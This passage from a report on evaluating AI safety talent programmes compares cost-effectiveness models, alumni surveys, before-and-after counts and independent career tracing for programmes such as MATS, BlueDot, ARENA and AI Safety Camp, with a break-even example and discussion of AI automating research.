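Atlas did badly because it was expensive and its teenage participants were furthest from a research career. Adjusting for time, productivity and people leaving AI cut its score about 70-fold, compared with about 20-fold for the university group, which included PhD students. The university group ranked first among the student programmes if future research lost value very quickly, and joint last if it lost value very slowly.

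CAIS chose the 20% annual discount because early researchers can have a large influence on a new subject. It guessed that mechanistic interpretability would have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research in eight years' time. Someone who thinks better models will make later research more useful could choose a negative discount rate instead. If research gains 20% in value each year, one year today is worth only 0.23 of a year in eight years' time. The choice between training students and professionals therefore depends partly on a disagreement about how AI research progresses, which data on alumni can't settle.

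Readers questioned the assumptions about ability most. CAIS rated the average Atlas participant at 1.1 times the average for machine-learning researchers, the average ML Safety Scholar at 0.9, and PhD students in the university group at 1.5. One reader asked where these figures came from, and which inputs reflected evidence from the programmes rather than CAIS's own views. Others couldn't see how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 QARYs. The modellers explained that they had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a subject ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before small deductions. One reader looked for the tenfold figure in the published code and found only values of one.

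The assumption matters because the models use direct funding of a scientist as the benchmark for training programmes. If the funded scientist had only average ability, the score would fall from 170 to about 17 QARYs per $1 million, just below ML Safety Scholars. CAIS wrote that ability might vary by several orders of magnitude, but that it was much less confident of identifying these differences in advance. Relevance is just as contentious, since CAIS reckoned that switching between two reasonable views about which research matters could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

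CAIS acknowledged that many of the model's inputs were first guesses, made after brief thought and then adjusted for consistency, and that the organisers of Atlas had been too busy to check the inputs for their programme. CAIS had also run some of the programmes it was rating, including ML Safety Scholars, which it had already discontinued. The model's unit of benefit covers only research, so a policy placement that put an excellent adviser in the Senate would score zero.

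CAIS published the code so that others could change the inputs, but it doesn't appear to have updated the estimates since 2023. They are more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for choosing a programme in 2026. Commenters on Arb's assessment used them this way. One assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would work for ten years, which gave 333 QARYs per $1 million for AI Safety Camp. After another objected, the first applied the 20% annual discount, which reduces ten years to about 4.5, and assumed that half the recruits would be engineers whose work barely counted. These changes lowered the estimate to about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before the recruits began work would halve it again.

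### An illustrative break-even calculation

A much simpler model shows why time matters so much. All the numbers in this example are invented. An experienced researcher takes a year off to run a programme for 30 people. Of these, 10%, or three people, enter the field because of the programme. They start work when the year ends, and each is half as productive as the organiser. If human research remains useful for T years from the start of the programme, the recruits contribute:

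30 × 0.10 × 0.5 × (T − 1) = 1.5 × (T − 1) researcher-years

After T years, the recruits will have contributed 1.5 × (T − 1) researcher-years. The organiser gave up one researcher-year, so the programme breaks even after about 1.7 years. After ten years the recruits will have contributed 13.5 researcher-years, so over a long horizon the organiser's lost research hardly matters.

If only 1% of participants are counterfactual recruits, the gain falls to 0.15 × (T − 1), and the programme needs about 7.7 years to break even. The two programmes could have equally satisfied participants and equally impressive alumni, because they differ only in how many participants would have entered the field anyway.

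Changing one assumption at a time gives these break-even points:

| Assumption | 10% counterfactual recruits | 1% counterfactual recruits |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7 years | 7.7 years |
| Recruits start after three years instead of one | 3.7 years | 9.7 years |
| Half the recruits never contribute anything | 2.3 years | 14.3 years |
| Research loses 20% of its value each year | 1.8 years | Never |
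| AI tools double each recruit's output | 1.3 years | 4.3 years |

"Never" appears because the recruits' contributions shrink each year and would total only 0.6 of the researcher-year the organiser gave up, however long they continued.

The example leaves out money and mentors' time. If each of the 30 participants also had an hour a week with a mentor for 12 weeks, the programme would use another 360 hours, or about 18% of a researcher's year. The break-even point would rise only to 1.8 years at 10% conversion, but to 8.9 years at 1%. The example also doesn't count anyone the recruits later train. A programme that produces future mentors could do much better than these figures, but only if enough time remains for several generations of trainees.

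### Short forecasts and AI that does research

T is short if advanced AI soon takes over most research, or if the decisions that matter most come early. A commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to outperform the best human experts by 2028. They guessed that about half of those who started in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, so they would give less priority to the earliest stages of training. In the example, losing half the recruits delays the break-even point from 1.7 to 2.3 years. If the 2028 forecast is right, even a programme with a high counterfactual effect would have little or no margin.

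Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often begin useful work less than a year after becoming involved. She thought short forecasts were mainly a reason against programmes for much younger people, such as high-school students. Her reply supports the one-year delay in the example, but the average recruit takes longer than the quickest ones, and useful work in the first year may be well below half an experienced researcher's output.

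AI systems are doing a growing share of the research at frontier labs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

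METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying AI's effect on Anthropic's progress. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

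Neither figure measures safety research, and AI may be worse at deciding which risks matter than at improving a score on a defined task. But humans' advantage in this kind of judgment may be shrinking too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

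Automation makes some skills obsolete before newcomers finish learning them, but it makes people with other skills more productive. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior staff who carry out other people's technical ideas to fall within two to five years. They reported that senior engineers noticed when AI-written code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted it and someone then had to redo the work. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These were employers' predictions, and when a reader asked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked.

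Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports part of this view. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If that pattern lasts, an extra year of good judgement is worth more than it used to be, and a recruit who has it could produce far more than the example assumes. But the pattern may have changed since the sessions ended, because much of the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research came after April.

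Together, these arguments favour programmes that help people who are already skilled to start safety work within months. A residency for experienced engineers has a short delay, and its participants already have much of the judgement that employers want. A course that mainly teaches beginners to implement known methods looks weaker, unless it is very cheap or leads quickly to something else. But a programme is most likely to change the careers of beginners. Experienced applicants may have several other ways into the field, so a programme that selects them to shorten its delay can lose its counterfactual effect.

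The argument about research applies less to policy and communications work. One commenter on Bergal's post thought that most of the field's impact came from helping people understand AI and its risks, and very little from research. The commenter who had worried about newcomers falling behind AI accepted that this applied much less to policy. But policy staff can also start too late, since someone who enters government after the main laws have passed may have little left to influence.

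A slower programme can still be worth funding under a short forecast if the forecast is uncertain. Suppose a funder thinks T is equally likely to be 2 years or 15. The programme with 1% conversion would yield 0.15 researcher-years in the short case and 2.1 in the long one, an average of about 1.1, slightly more than the organiser gave up. A funder who considered only the short case would reject it. A funder could reasonably give the short case extra weight, because the field would have less time to prepare and each researcher might matter more. In this example, the programme would stop being worthwhile if research in the short case were more than about 1.3 times as valuable as in the long one.

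## What participants and people in the field report in surveys

Surveys are the usual way to estimate how many participants would have entered AI safety without a programme. Funders ask people in the field what influenced their careers, and programmes ask alumni where they work and what helped them get there. Respondents can describe things nobody else would notice, such as a conversation that changed their plans. But the results depend on who receives a survey and who replies.

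### Coefficient Giving's surveys of the field

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, ran its first large survey in autumn 2020 to learn what had led people to work on long-term risks, mainly from AI and engineered diseases, or to recruit others for that work. It asked advisers in each field to suggest people with promising careers, then invited 242 of those people and offered each $200. About 90% (217 people) replied, although the questions probably took around three hours.

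Respondents listed everything since their early teens that had helped them do more good than people of similar ability and background, then chose the four most important items. The 867 answers included medical school and "my mom". Open Philanthropy linked 45–50% of them to effective altruism (a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can) or closely related communities. The rest were mostly personal traits, family and ordinary life events.

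Respondents also rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups by how much each had helped or hindered them. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and groups and online forums 10–20%. The highest-rated items scored about 40 times as much as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. Eli Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that a wider gap had seemed plausible before the survey, with a few efforts mattering over 100 times more than the rest.

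Open Philanthropy gave more weight to survey respondents whose careers it expected to do more good, so one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50. OpenAI ranked much higher with these weights than without them, because its employees had high weights and tended to credit their employer. The weighted results therefore partly reflect the funder's view of whose work mattered.

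Coefficient ran a similar survey in 2023. Its 329 respondents included staff at AI companies, research and policy organisations, and capacity-building organisations, along with promising people early in their careers. They again named their four most important influences without choosing from a list. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient's capacity-building team was funding.

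| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online course | 5 | 2% |

The low figure for MATS doesn't show that it did little for its participants. Most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, while university groups and 80,000 Hours had reached far more people over many more years. A programme that transformed 20 careers would score lower than one that moderately helped 80. The counts at the bottom of the table are also too small to rank programmes, since two more mentions would have put MATS ahead of Redwood's bootcamps.

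### How the choice of respondents affects the answer

Coefficient found some of its 2023 respondents through capacity-building organisations, which know the people they have helped. This could have substantially raised the 60% figure (about 197 of 329 respondents). To illustrate with invented numbers, if 100 respondents came from funded organisations' contact lists and 90 of them named such an organisation, only 107 of the other 229 (47%) would have done so.

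In a more extreme example, 61% of respondents to a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users called it the resource of its kind that had most influenced their careers. In Coefficient's survey a year later, only 20% put it among their top four influences of any kind. The questions and respondents both differed, and people who answer a survey from 80,000 Hours are likely to have used its advice.

Respondents also knew that a major funder would read their answers. In 2020 Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer, and some respondents worked for organisations it might fund. Open Philanthropy tried to encourage criticism by telling people that even gut feelings were useful. Bergal warns that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees more readily because Coefficient was asking. She says her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

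It is harder to correct for people who were never in the sample. If two student groups each bring 20 people into AI safety, but one puts off five other students and the other puts off 40, both would get the same score in a survey of people now in the field. Rose acknowledged this problem, describing the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". People who had bad experiences but stayed could still report them, and respondents were more often negative about organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community, which tries to improve human reasoning. But anyone those organisations had driven away completely was unlikely to be invited to take the survey.

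Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Neel Nanda told Bergal that he discovered the field through online fiction at 14, went to a summer camp, joined a student group in Cambridge and had a call with 80,000 Hours. He then did three research internships and found a mentor at Anthropic. Each step may have helped, but if every organisation counted him as a new researcher, their combined total would overstate the number of people who had entered the field.

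Coefficient's surveys are good evidence that organised programmes matter to many people who now work on AI risk. Respondents could name influences such as a parent or a favourite book, yet many named a student group, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain this. But the surveys can't show what share of participants a programme helps, because they sample people who stayed in the field.

### MATS's surveys of its alumni

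An alumni survey partly avoids this problem because it starts with everyone who took part. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%.

Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The independent category can include both well-funded researchers and people looking for work. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that staying was worthwhile.

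Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first interview round. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. During or after the programme, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, which 45% had written.

MATS reports that 78% of respondents thought these publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a chance of one in ten. Another 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

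In a MATS survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, considered this possibly the most important finding. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field anyway, so MATS might be measuring whom it selects rather than its effect on them. That is plausible, but some respondents may have been willing to work unpaid because they knew of no other way to get a particular mentor.

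Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that its main goal is to speed up careers. The survey doesn't test that goal well. It covers how much sooner people published, but someone who would never have written their paper without MATS can't say how many months it saved. MATS also didn't report how much sooner respondents had found a job.

A few respondents described drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another had strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor by leaving temporarily to do unrelated work. A third came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. One respondent, or 1.4%, was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS found two more among people who responded too late to be included in the statistics. According to MATS, two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining,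 the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text.

### How much the missing answers could matter

Since 72 people made up 46% of alumni, MATS had about 157 alumni in all, and 85 of them didn't reply. About 56 of those who did reply were working on alignment. If none of the others stayed in the field, the true share was:

56 ÷ 157 = 36%

This is the lowest figure consistent with the survey, if respondents answered accurately. Less extreme assumptions give higher figures:

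| Share of the 85 non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half the respondents' rate (39%) | 57% |
| The same as respondents (78%) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

If independent researchers don't count, the lowest possible figure falls to 22%, because only about 35 respondents had a job or internship.

The worst case, a figure near 36%, is unlikely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, but so do people with demanding jobs in it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Chris Clay looked up more than 600 people from MATS and eight other fellowships, also suggests that around 80% were still in AI safety. The comparison isn't exact because it covers other programmes and years.

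The range from 36% to 90% accounts only for response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't. Even if all 157 had replied, MATS would still not have known how many would have entered the field without it.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. The 123 respondents came from every cohort up to that summer, most of them from the latest three. MATS later counted 446 fellows over its history. If it could have contacted roughly that many, about 28% replied. At that rate, even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the survey would show only that at least 28% of all fellows did.

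MATS broke down the results by cohort for 106 of these respondents. About 64% had published something since the programme, close to the 2024 figure. Older cohorts usually did better, partly because they had had more time.

MATS's job figures from 2025 are less reliable. Adding up the cohorts gives about 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, which is possible only if most people were counted in both categories. MATS's summary gives a lower range for AI safety organisations, from 50% to over 80%. MATS also treated blank answers as "no", which would make some outcomes look worse than they were. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper limit on its effect.

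More recently, MATS has advertised that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. The 80% figure is close to the 78% from 2024, but it covers more cohorts and a broader range of work, so it doesn't confirm the earlier result.

### BlueDot's before-and-after comparison

In June 2024, BlueDot Impact announced that the share of its 2022 alignment course participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. Its write-up, *2022 AI Alignment Course*, reports that 450 people applied and 342 received offers. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, they searched LinkedIn and personal websites, surveyed alumni, and counted 123 working on it roughly full-time. That is 36% of the 342, slightly below the announced figure.

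BlueDot's comparison doesn't account for what the same people would have done in those two years without the course. They had applied to study AI safety, so many were presumably already looking for a way in. The field was also growing quickly, and anyone who was a student in 2022 might have graduated and found a job. Because 95% of the group started outside the field, the share working in it had little room to fall. If a quarter of the 324 people not yet in AI safety would have entered it anyway, they would make up 81 of the 105 additional workers, leaving 24 attributable to the course.

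BlueDot made its own estimate of the course's effect, based on what people had planned when they applied. Of the 105, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot thinks most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course.

This is a much more cautious claim than "from 5% to 37%", and it considerably raises the cost per new researcher. At about £440 a student, the course cost roughly £150,000. That is £1,400 per person if all 105 are counted, £7,500 if only 20 are, and about £13,700 if "most of the 20" means only 11. All three would be cheap compared with a year's stipend for one fellow, but they don't account for other programmes the same people may have attended in between.

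Even the estimate of 20 depends on staff judging the effect of their own course. Someone who listed no career plans in January 2022 may still have been curious enough to find the field through a friend without the course, while some of the 85 with tentative plans might have dropped them without it. In 2024 Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, pointed out that people sign up because the subject already appeals to them, so organisers can never know which later steps the course caused. Thomas-Walters quotes this and argues that comparing participants with rejected applicants could provide at least part of the answer.

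BlueDot also didn't know how many of the 342 had attended the sessions or done the reading. Some of the 123 may have dropped out after a week. It has since started tracking attendance, which will let it exclude people who barely took part. But if regular attenders do better, that could be because the keenest people attend most.

In Coefficient's 2023 survey, only five of 329 respondents put BlueDot's online course among their top four influences, although the course had 342 places in its 2022 round alone. Many course participants had not yet changed careers in 2023, and some people who studied the same material in a student group may have credited the group instead. Still, the result fits the view that the course more often supported career plans people already had than prompted new ones.

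BlueDot now advertises that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. Thomas-Walters criticises it for not defining an impactful role or explaining the calculation. A quarter of the 10,000 alumni BlueDot mentions would be 2,500 people, well over twice the estimated size of the whole field in 2025. So BlueDot probably counts jobs outside AI safety, or bases the figure only on recent courses or survey respondents.

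### What other programmes report

Thomas-Walters looked at what 17 capacity-building organisations published about their results. None compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. LASR Labs said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The Talos Network said in a donation appeal that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) had gone into relevant work.

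The audit also found that no programme had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. That finding may be slightly too harsh, because AI Safety Camp's founders set public targets in 2018. The audit found that only the camp had paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. That assessment included a survey by Arb Research.

ARENA publishes some of the most detailed reports. In its eighth edition, in May and June 2026, all 26 people who finished answered questions at the start and the end. They rated their ability in each subject out of 10, estimated how long they would have needed to learn it alone, and chose their favourite part of the course, as ARENA reports:

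| Week | Ability before | Ability after | Weeks needed alone | Chose it as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (optional) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Model evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1 |

The other three participants preferred the final projects or careers week.

The week on model evaluations produced the biggest rise in self-rated ability, but participants thought they could have learned that material almost as quickly on their own. So the amount people learn on a course is a poor guide to how much the course adds. The ratings also measure confidence rather than test performance, and people's idea of what a "6" means can change as they discover how much there is to know. When ARENA asked about this, most participants said their first ratings had been broadly accurate, although a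 significant minority said they had underestimated themselves.

By the end of the course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. ARENA made clear that all six had received their offers before the course began, so the course did not lead to those offers. Six more participants were still in hiring processes, including the two that resulted from being at LISA. ARENA's report on the fifth edition, in 2025, lists eight people with confirmed offers, but it notes that some were offers to continue existing work.

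Satisfaction scores provide even less evidence about careers. Participants rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10 in the sixth edition, 9.7 in the seventh and 8.8 in the eighth. But in the seventh, participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 in the eighth. People who are already committed to the field when they arrive may enjoy a course most even though it changes their minds least.

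ARENA's surveys have no missing answers because participants complete them before they go home, but by then nobody has had time to change careers. Alumni had more time before MATS's 2024 survey, but fewer than half of them completed it. A programme that wants both a high response rate and enough time for careers to change has to keep contacting alumni, pay them to reply or look up what they are doing.

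TARA, a part-time course based on ARENA's material, tried to measure how much a fixed structure helps people finish. Its paper, *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, reports that 19 participants estimated their chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, with nine putting it at 30% or lower. If they were right, the weekly sessions made a substantial difference to whether people finished. But these were guesses by people who had just found the sessions useful, and people who finish a curriculum don't necessarily go on to a career in AI safety.

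Kairos took a different approach in 2026, when it announced $50 million from Coefficient for its next two years. An AI agent searched for everyone who had taken part in its programmes, including SPAR, and staff checked the results by hand. Kairos (2026) found around 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations. Thomas-Walters describes this as a review of around 80 people, but that is only the number who had moved into such jobs.

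Kairos didn't publish that larger number. Two recent SPAR rounds alone had about 800 places, so the conversion rate may well be under 10%, though many of those participants have had little time to find a job. Kairos believes it was the main cause of a large share of the 80 careers, partly because many of these people hadn't attended any other safety programme. That rules out other programmes as the cause for those people, but they may have been persuaded by a friend or an article, or have already decided on the career.

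Kairos also says its most promising participants now start useful work within about five to nine months, instead of the one to three years it used to expect. This would make training worthwhile even if little time remains before AI takes over most research. But the estimate covers only roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of student organisers. If Kairos judges promise partly by how quickly people progress, that selection would itself shorten the estimate.

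### What people say helped them

Alumni may be better at describing how a programme helped them than at guessing what would have happened without it. Surveys by MATS and ARENA asked about this in different ways:

| What helped | MATS 2024, in job applications | MATS 2025, people who named it | ARENA 2026, people who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 49% | 32 | 18 of 26 |
| Credentials or career prospects | 38% | 30 | 4 of 26 |
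| Contacts | – | 24 | 12 of 26 |
| Mentor's reference | – | 21 | – |
| Support from programme staff | – | 13 | – |
| Confidence | – | – | 5 of 26 |

Skills come first in all three surveys. MATS nevertheless says in its summary of the 2025 results that contacts and credentials dominate and that people named skills less often. This doesn't match its own figures, although the gap between skills (32 mentions) and a stronger CV (30) is too small to mean much. The summary makes more sense if a mentor's reference counts as a credential, because references and stronger CVs together received 51 mentions, though some people may have named both.

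ARENA's participants rarely mentioned credentials, perhaps because they answered before most had applied for jobs. Unlike MATS, a bootcamp also has no research mentor who can recommend someone after months of working together. MATS mentors also rate their fellows, which provides separate evidence of how well the fellows performed.

MATS also asked its 2024 respondents which parts of the programme were most valuable. 82% said that their peers had provided a significant part of the value or more, compared with 72% for mentorship. Mentors who had little time or experience tended to be the least helpful. These results suggest that a programme loses something valuable when fellows work alone, even if each has an excellent mentor. They don't show that a programme could replace its mentors with more fellows, because good mentors are probably one reason that strong fellows apply.

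Most respondents (63%) had met a research collaborator at MATS, while 15% had made none of the types of connection listed in the survey. Nearly half still wanted more contacts with possible collaborators, and 39% wanted job recommendations.

Personal encouragement may matter more than these categories suggest, since a survey that asks about skills, contacts and CVs could easily miss it. In the 2020 survey, once Open Philanthropy added conversations with particular people to its list of influences, they received about 30% of the credit, compared with about 40% for organisations. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that students at Harvard's safety club had noticed him, believed in him and pushed him to apply for things. Marius Hobbhahn said a grant had motivated him partly because someone thought he was good enough to bet money on.

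How much a programme adds to the field depends partly on whether fellows benefit more from the skills they learn or the credentials they gain. Fellows who learn to run better experiments add something to the field whoever hires them, but a famous mentor's reference may only move a fellow ahead of an equally good applicant. The reference can still save an employer weeks of assessing candidates, or persuade it to hire someone it would have overlooked. Alumni usually can't tell which of these happened, because they never see the other applications. Employers do see them, but none of these surveys asked employers.

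## What independent tracing of careers and papers shows

Career tracing doesn't depend on former participants answering surveys. An evaluator looks up what each person on a list of participants went on to do, using publication records, LinkedIn profiles and employers' websites. BlueDot and Kairos have done this for their own alumni, and outsiders have done it for AI Safety Camp and for nine fellowships. Another group started from tens of thousands of conference papers and looked for the programmes behind them.

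### AI Safety Camp: 101 careers

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024, traces 101 participants and includes a small survey. Sam Holton, who led the work, chose people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps because enough time had passed for their careers to develop and because all three camps ran online, which removed differences in location. The evaluators compared each person's publications before and after the camp, excluding papers that came out of the camp project or its continuation.

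Forty-eight of the 101 had published something on AI or AI safety, and another 19 had written only less formal pieces, such as posts on LessWrong. Twenty-one people (20.8%) had no publication before the camp and at least one afterwards. Holton treated this as the optimistic figure and calculated a stricter one by excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related subject. That left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career towards AI safety.

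This filter can err in both directions. It excludes an experienced machine-learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety, who might be its most valuable recruit. It includes a beginner who had already decided on safety research and would have published two years later anyway. Papers on AI in general also counted, so some of the 21 may not work on safety at all.

Holton described Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight. Arb Research didn't credit the camp for every participant's success. Rai Pokorny, for example, was a software engineer at Google before the camp and later joined an alignment team at OpenAI. Holton thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in that move.

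The camp's organisers had also made their own list of posts held by alumni of all the camps, about 47 at 24 organisations, including internships and founders' roles. One person can appear several times, and the list does not show what the camp contributed. It was also hard to keep complete. In a discussion under *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an organiser realised he had missed two of the four alumni then working at Apollo Research, and apparently a follow-up grant.

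The survey covered all the camps, and 24 of about 249 participants replied. Four of them (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in starting alignment work, though Arb Research elsewhere gives the number as five. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp made no difference to those who didn't reply, the share who found it pivotal falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

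Survey respondents were probably more involved in the field than other participants. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, whereas fewer than half of the traced group had published anything on AI. The measures differ, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the survey results overstate involvement, but a programme that relied on the survey alone would have reported the 71%.

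Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable estimate and predicted, with 70% confidence, that a camp run in the same way would convert 5–10% of its participants. That range is fairly narrow for a result based on eight people. Even if Holton classified all eight correctly and the 101 were a random sample of the people such camps attract, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many clear cases there were.

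### What a new researcher costs

The conversion rate leads directly to a cost:

Cost per new researcher = spending ÷ (conversion rate × participants)

The organisers had proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. Arb Research assumed 100 participants a year, since numbers had grown from 32 at the fourth camp to 130 at the ninth, not counting project leads. Combining the two budgets with the two ends of the 5–10% range gives four cases:

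| Case | Spending | Conversion rate | New researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
| Lower middle | $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
| Upper middle | $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| Pessimistic | $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The assessment's summary quotes only the two middle cases, $12,000–30,000. These pair the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one, which implies that a better-funded camp would convert twice as many people. If extra money doesn't change the rate, the traced figure of 7.9% gives a cost of about $7,600 with the small budget and $38,000 with the large one. The spread between the four cases therefore comes more from the budget than from uncertainty about how well the camp works. That uncertainty would matter more if the survey's minimum of 1.6% were right, because the cost would then be $37,500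 or $187,500.

For comparison, Arb Research looked at Long-Term Future Fund grants to people learning the skills for safety research, which averaged $53,000 for a full year. Even if every such grant had produced a researcher who would otherwise have done something else, the camp would be cheaper in three of the four cases. But the comparison is imperfect, because someone with a year's full-time training should be further along than someone who has just finished a part-time project.

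The formula also counts only what donors spend, which understates the resources the field puts into the camp. If 100 participants each work ten hours a week for 13 weeks, they put in 13,000 hours. That is about 1,600 hours, or most of a working year, for each of eight new researchers. Some of those hours produce useful research, and participants give them willingly, so a donor may reasonably leave them out.

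The camp's cost per new researcher also looks too low when people attend several programmes, because it includes only the camp's share of what donors spent on them. One commenter on the assessment had done a camp project, BlueDot's course, and MATS with its extension, followed by about a year of independent research on a grant, all paid for by donors.

### The conflict of interest and other objections

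AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and paid $10,000 for it. The consultancy's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp and had friends in its community, according to a note added to the report. One of the organisers said Holton had no connection with the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and organisers could comment on the report before publication.

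Arb Research described its co-founder Leech, then a PhD student at Bristol, as representative of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. The four or five people it counted in that group therefore included one of its own directors.

A critic on LessWrong thought people could very rarely bring themselves to publish strong criticism of someone who was paying them. Linda Linsefors, who runs the camp with Remmelt Ellen, replied that the payment was a one-off and that the organisers had wanted to test their own beliefs. The critic thought this helped only a little, because evaluators feel indebted to a client even when they expect no more work, and future clients may notice how they treated this one. Ellen agreed that readers should treat the report with some scepticism.

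Holton preferred 7.9% to the 20.8% and 16.7% that would have pleased the client more, and showed the arithmetic so that others could redo it. Both choices are somewhat reassuring. But the selection of those eight people was a judgement, and readers can't check it without going through all 21 careers themselves.

Other critics doubted that the result applied to the camp as a whole. Jan Kulveit argued in a comment on Arb Research's report that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one thing. Holton replied that this was why the main estimate came from three similar online camps. Leech thought the report should have stressed more that the estimate probably doesn't generalise. He said the camp had mainly encouraged him and reduced his doubts about whether he could do the work. He guessed that about a quarter of his cohort had needed this, and that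 it would work 20 times better in person. If so, a study of online camps would miss much of what the earlier in-person camps achieved.

The estimate may be too high for later camps because it depends on the camp running in the same way, and by 2023 the camp relied more on project leads who were not established researchers. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, who recommended against funding that year's edition, thought the leads were markedly weaker than before, so gave little weight to past results. Linsefors argued that the newer structure makes up for this because leads must write detailed plans and take an active part in their own projects. Nobody has traced enough participants from the later camps to show who was right.

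Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that Arb Research's evaluation of AI Safety Camp had left out the benefits to people who lead projects. Some MATS alumni credited AI Safety Camp and SPAR with teaching them to lead research, and Kidd thought the field was shorter of good research leads than of engineers. Holton agreed that studying this would be a valuable follow-up, and explained that the evaluators had treated effects they couldn't measure as negligible to be conservative. They also assumed that the camp had no bad effects on its participants or the field, which was a less conservative choice.

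Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it moves people from one stage of a pipeline to the next. Linsefors rejected the idea of a pipeline because participants come to the camp at every stage and some come back. One person who had led a project the year before had just joined someone else's as an ordinary member.

### How people move between fellowships

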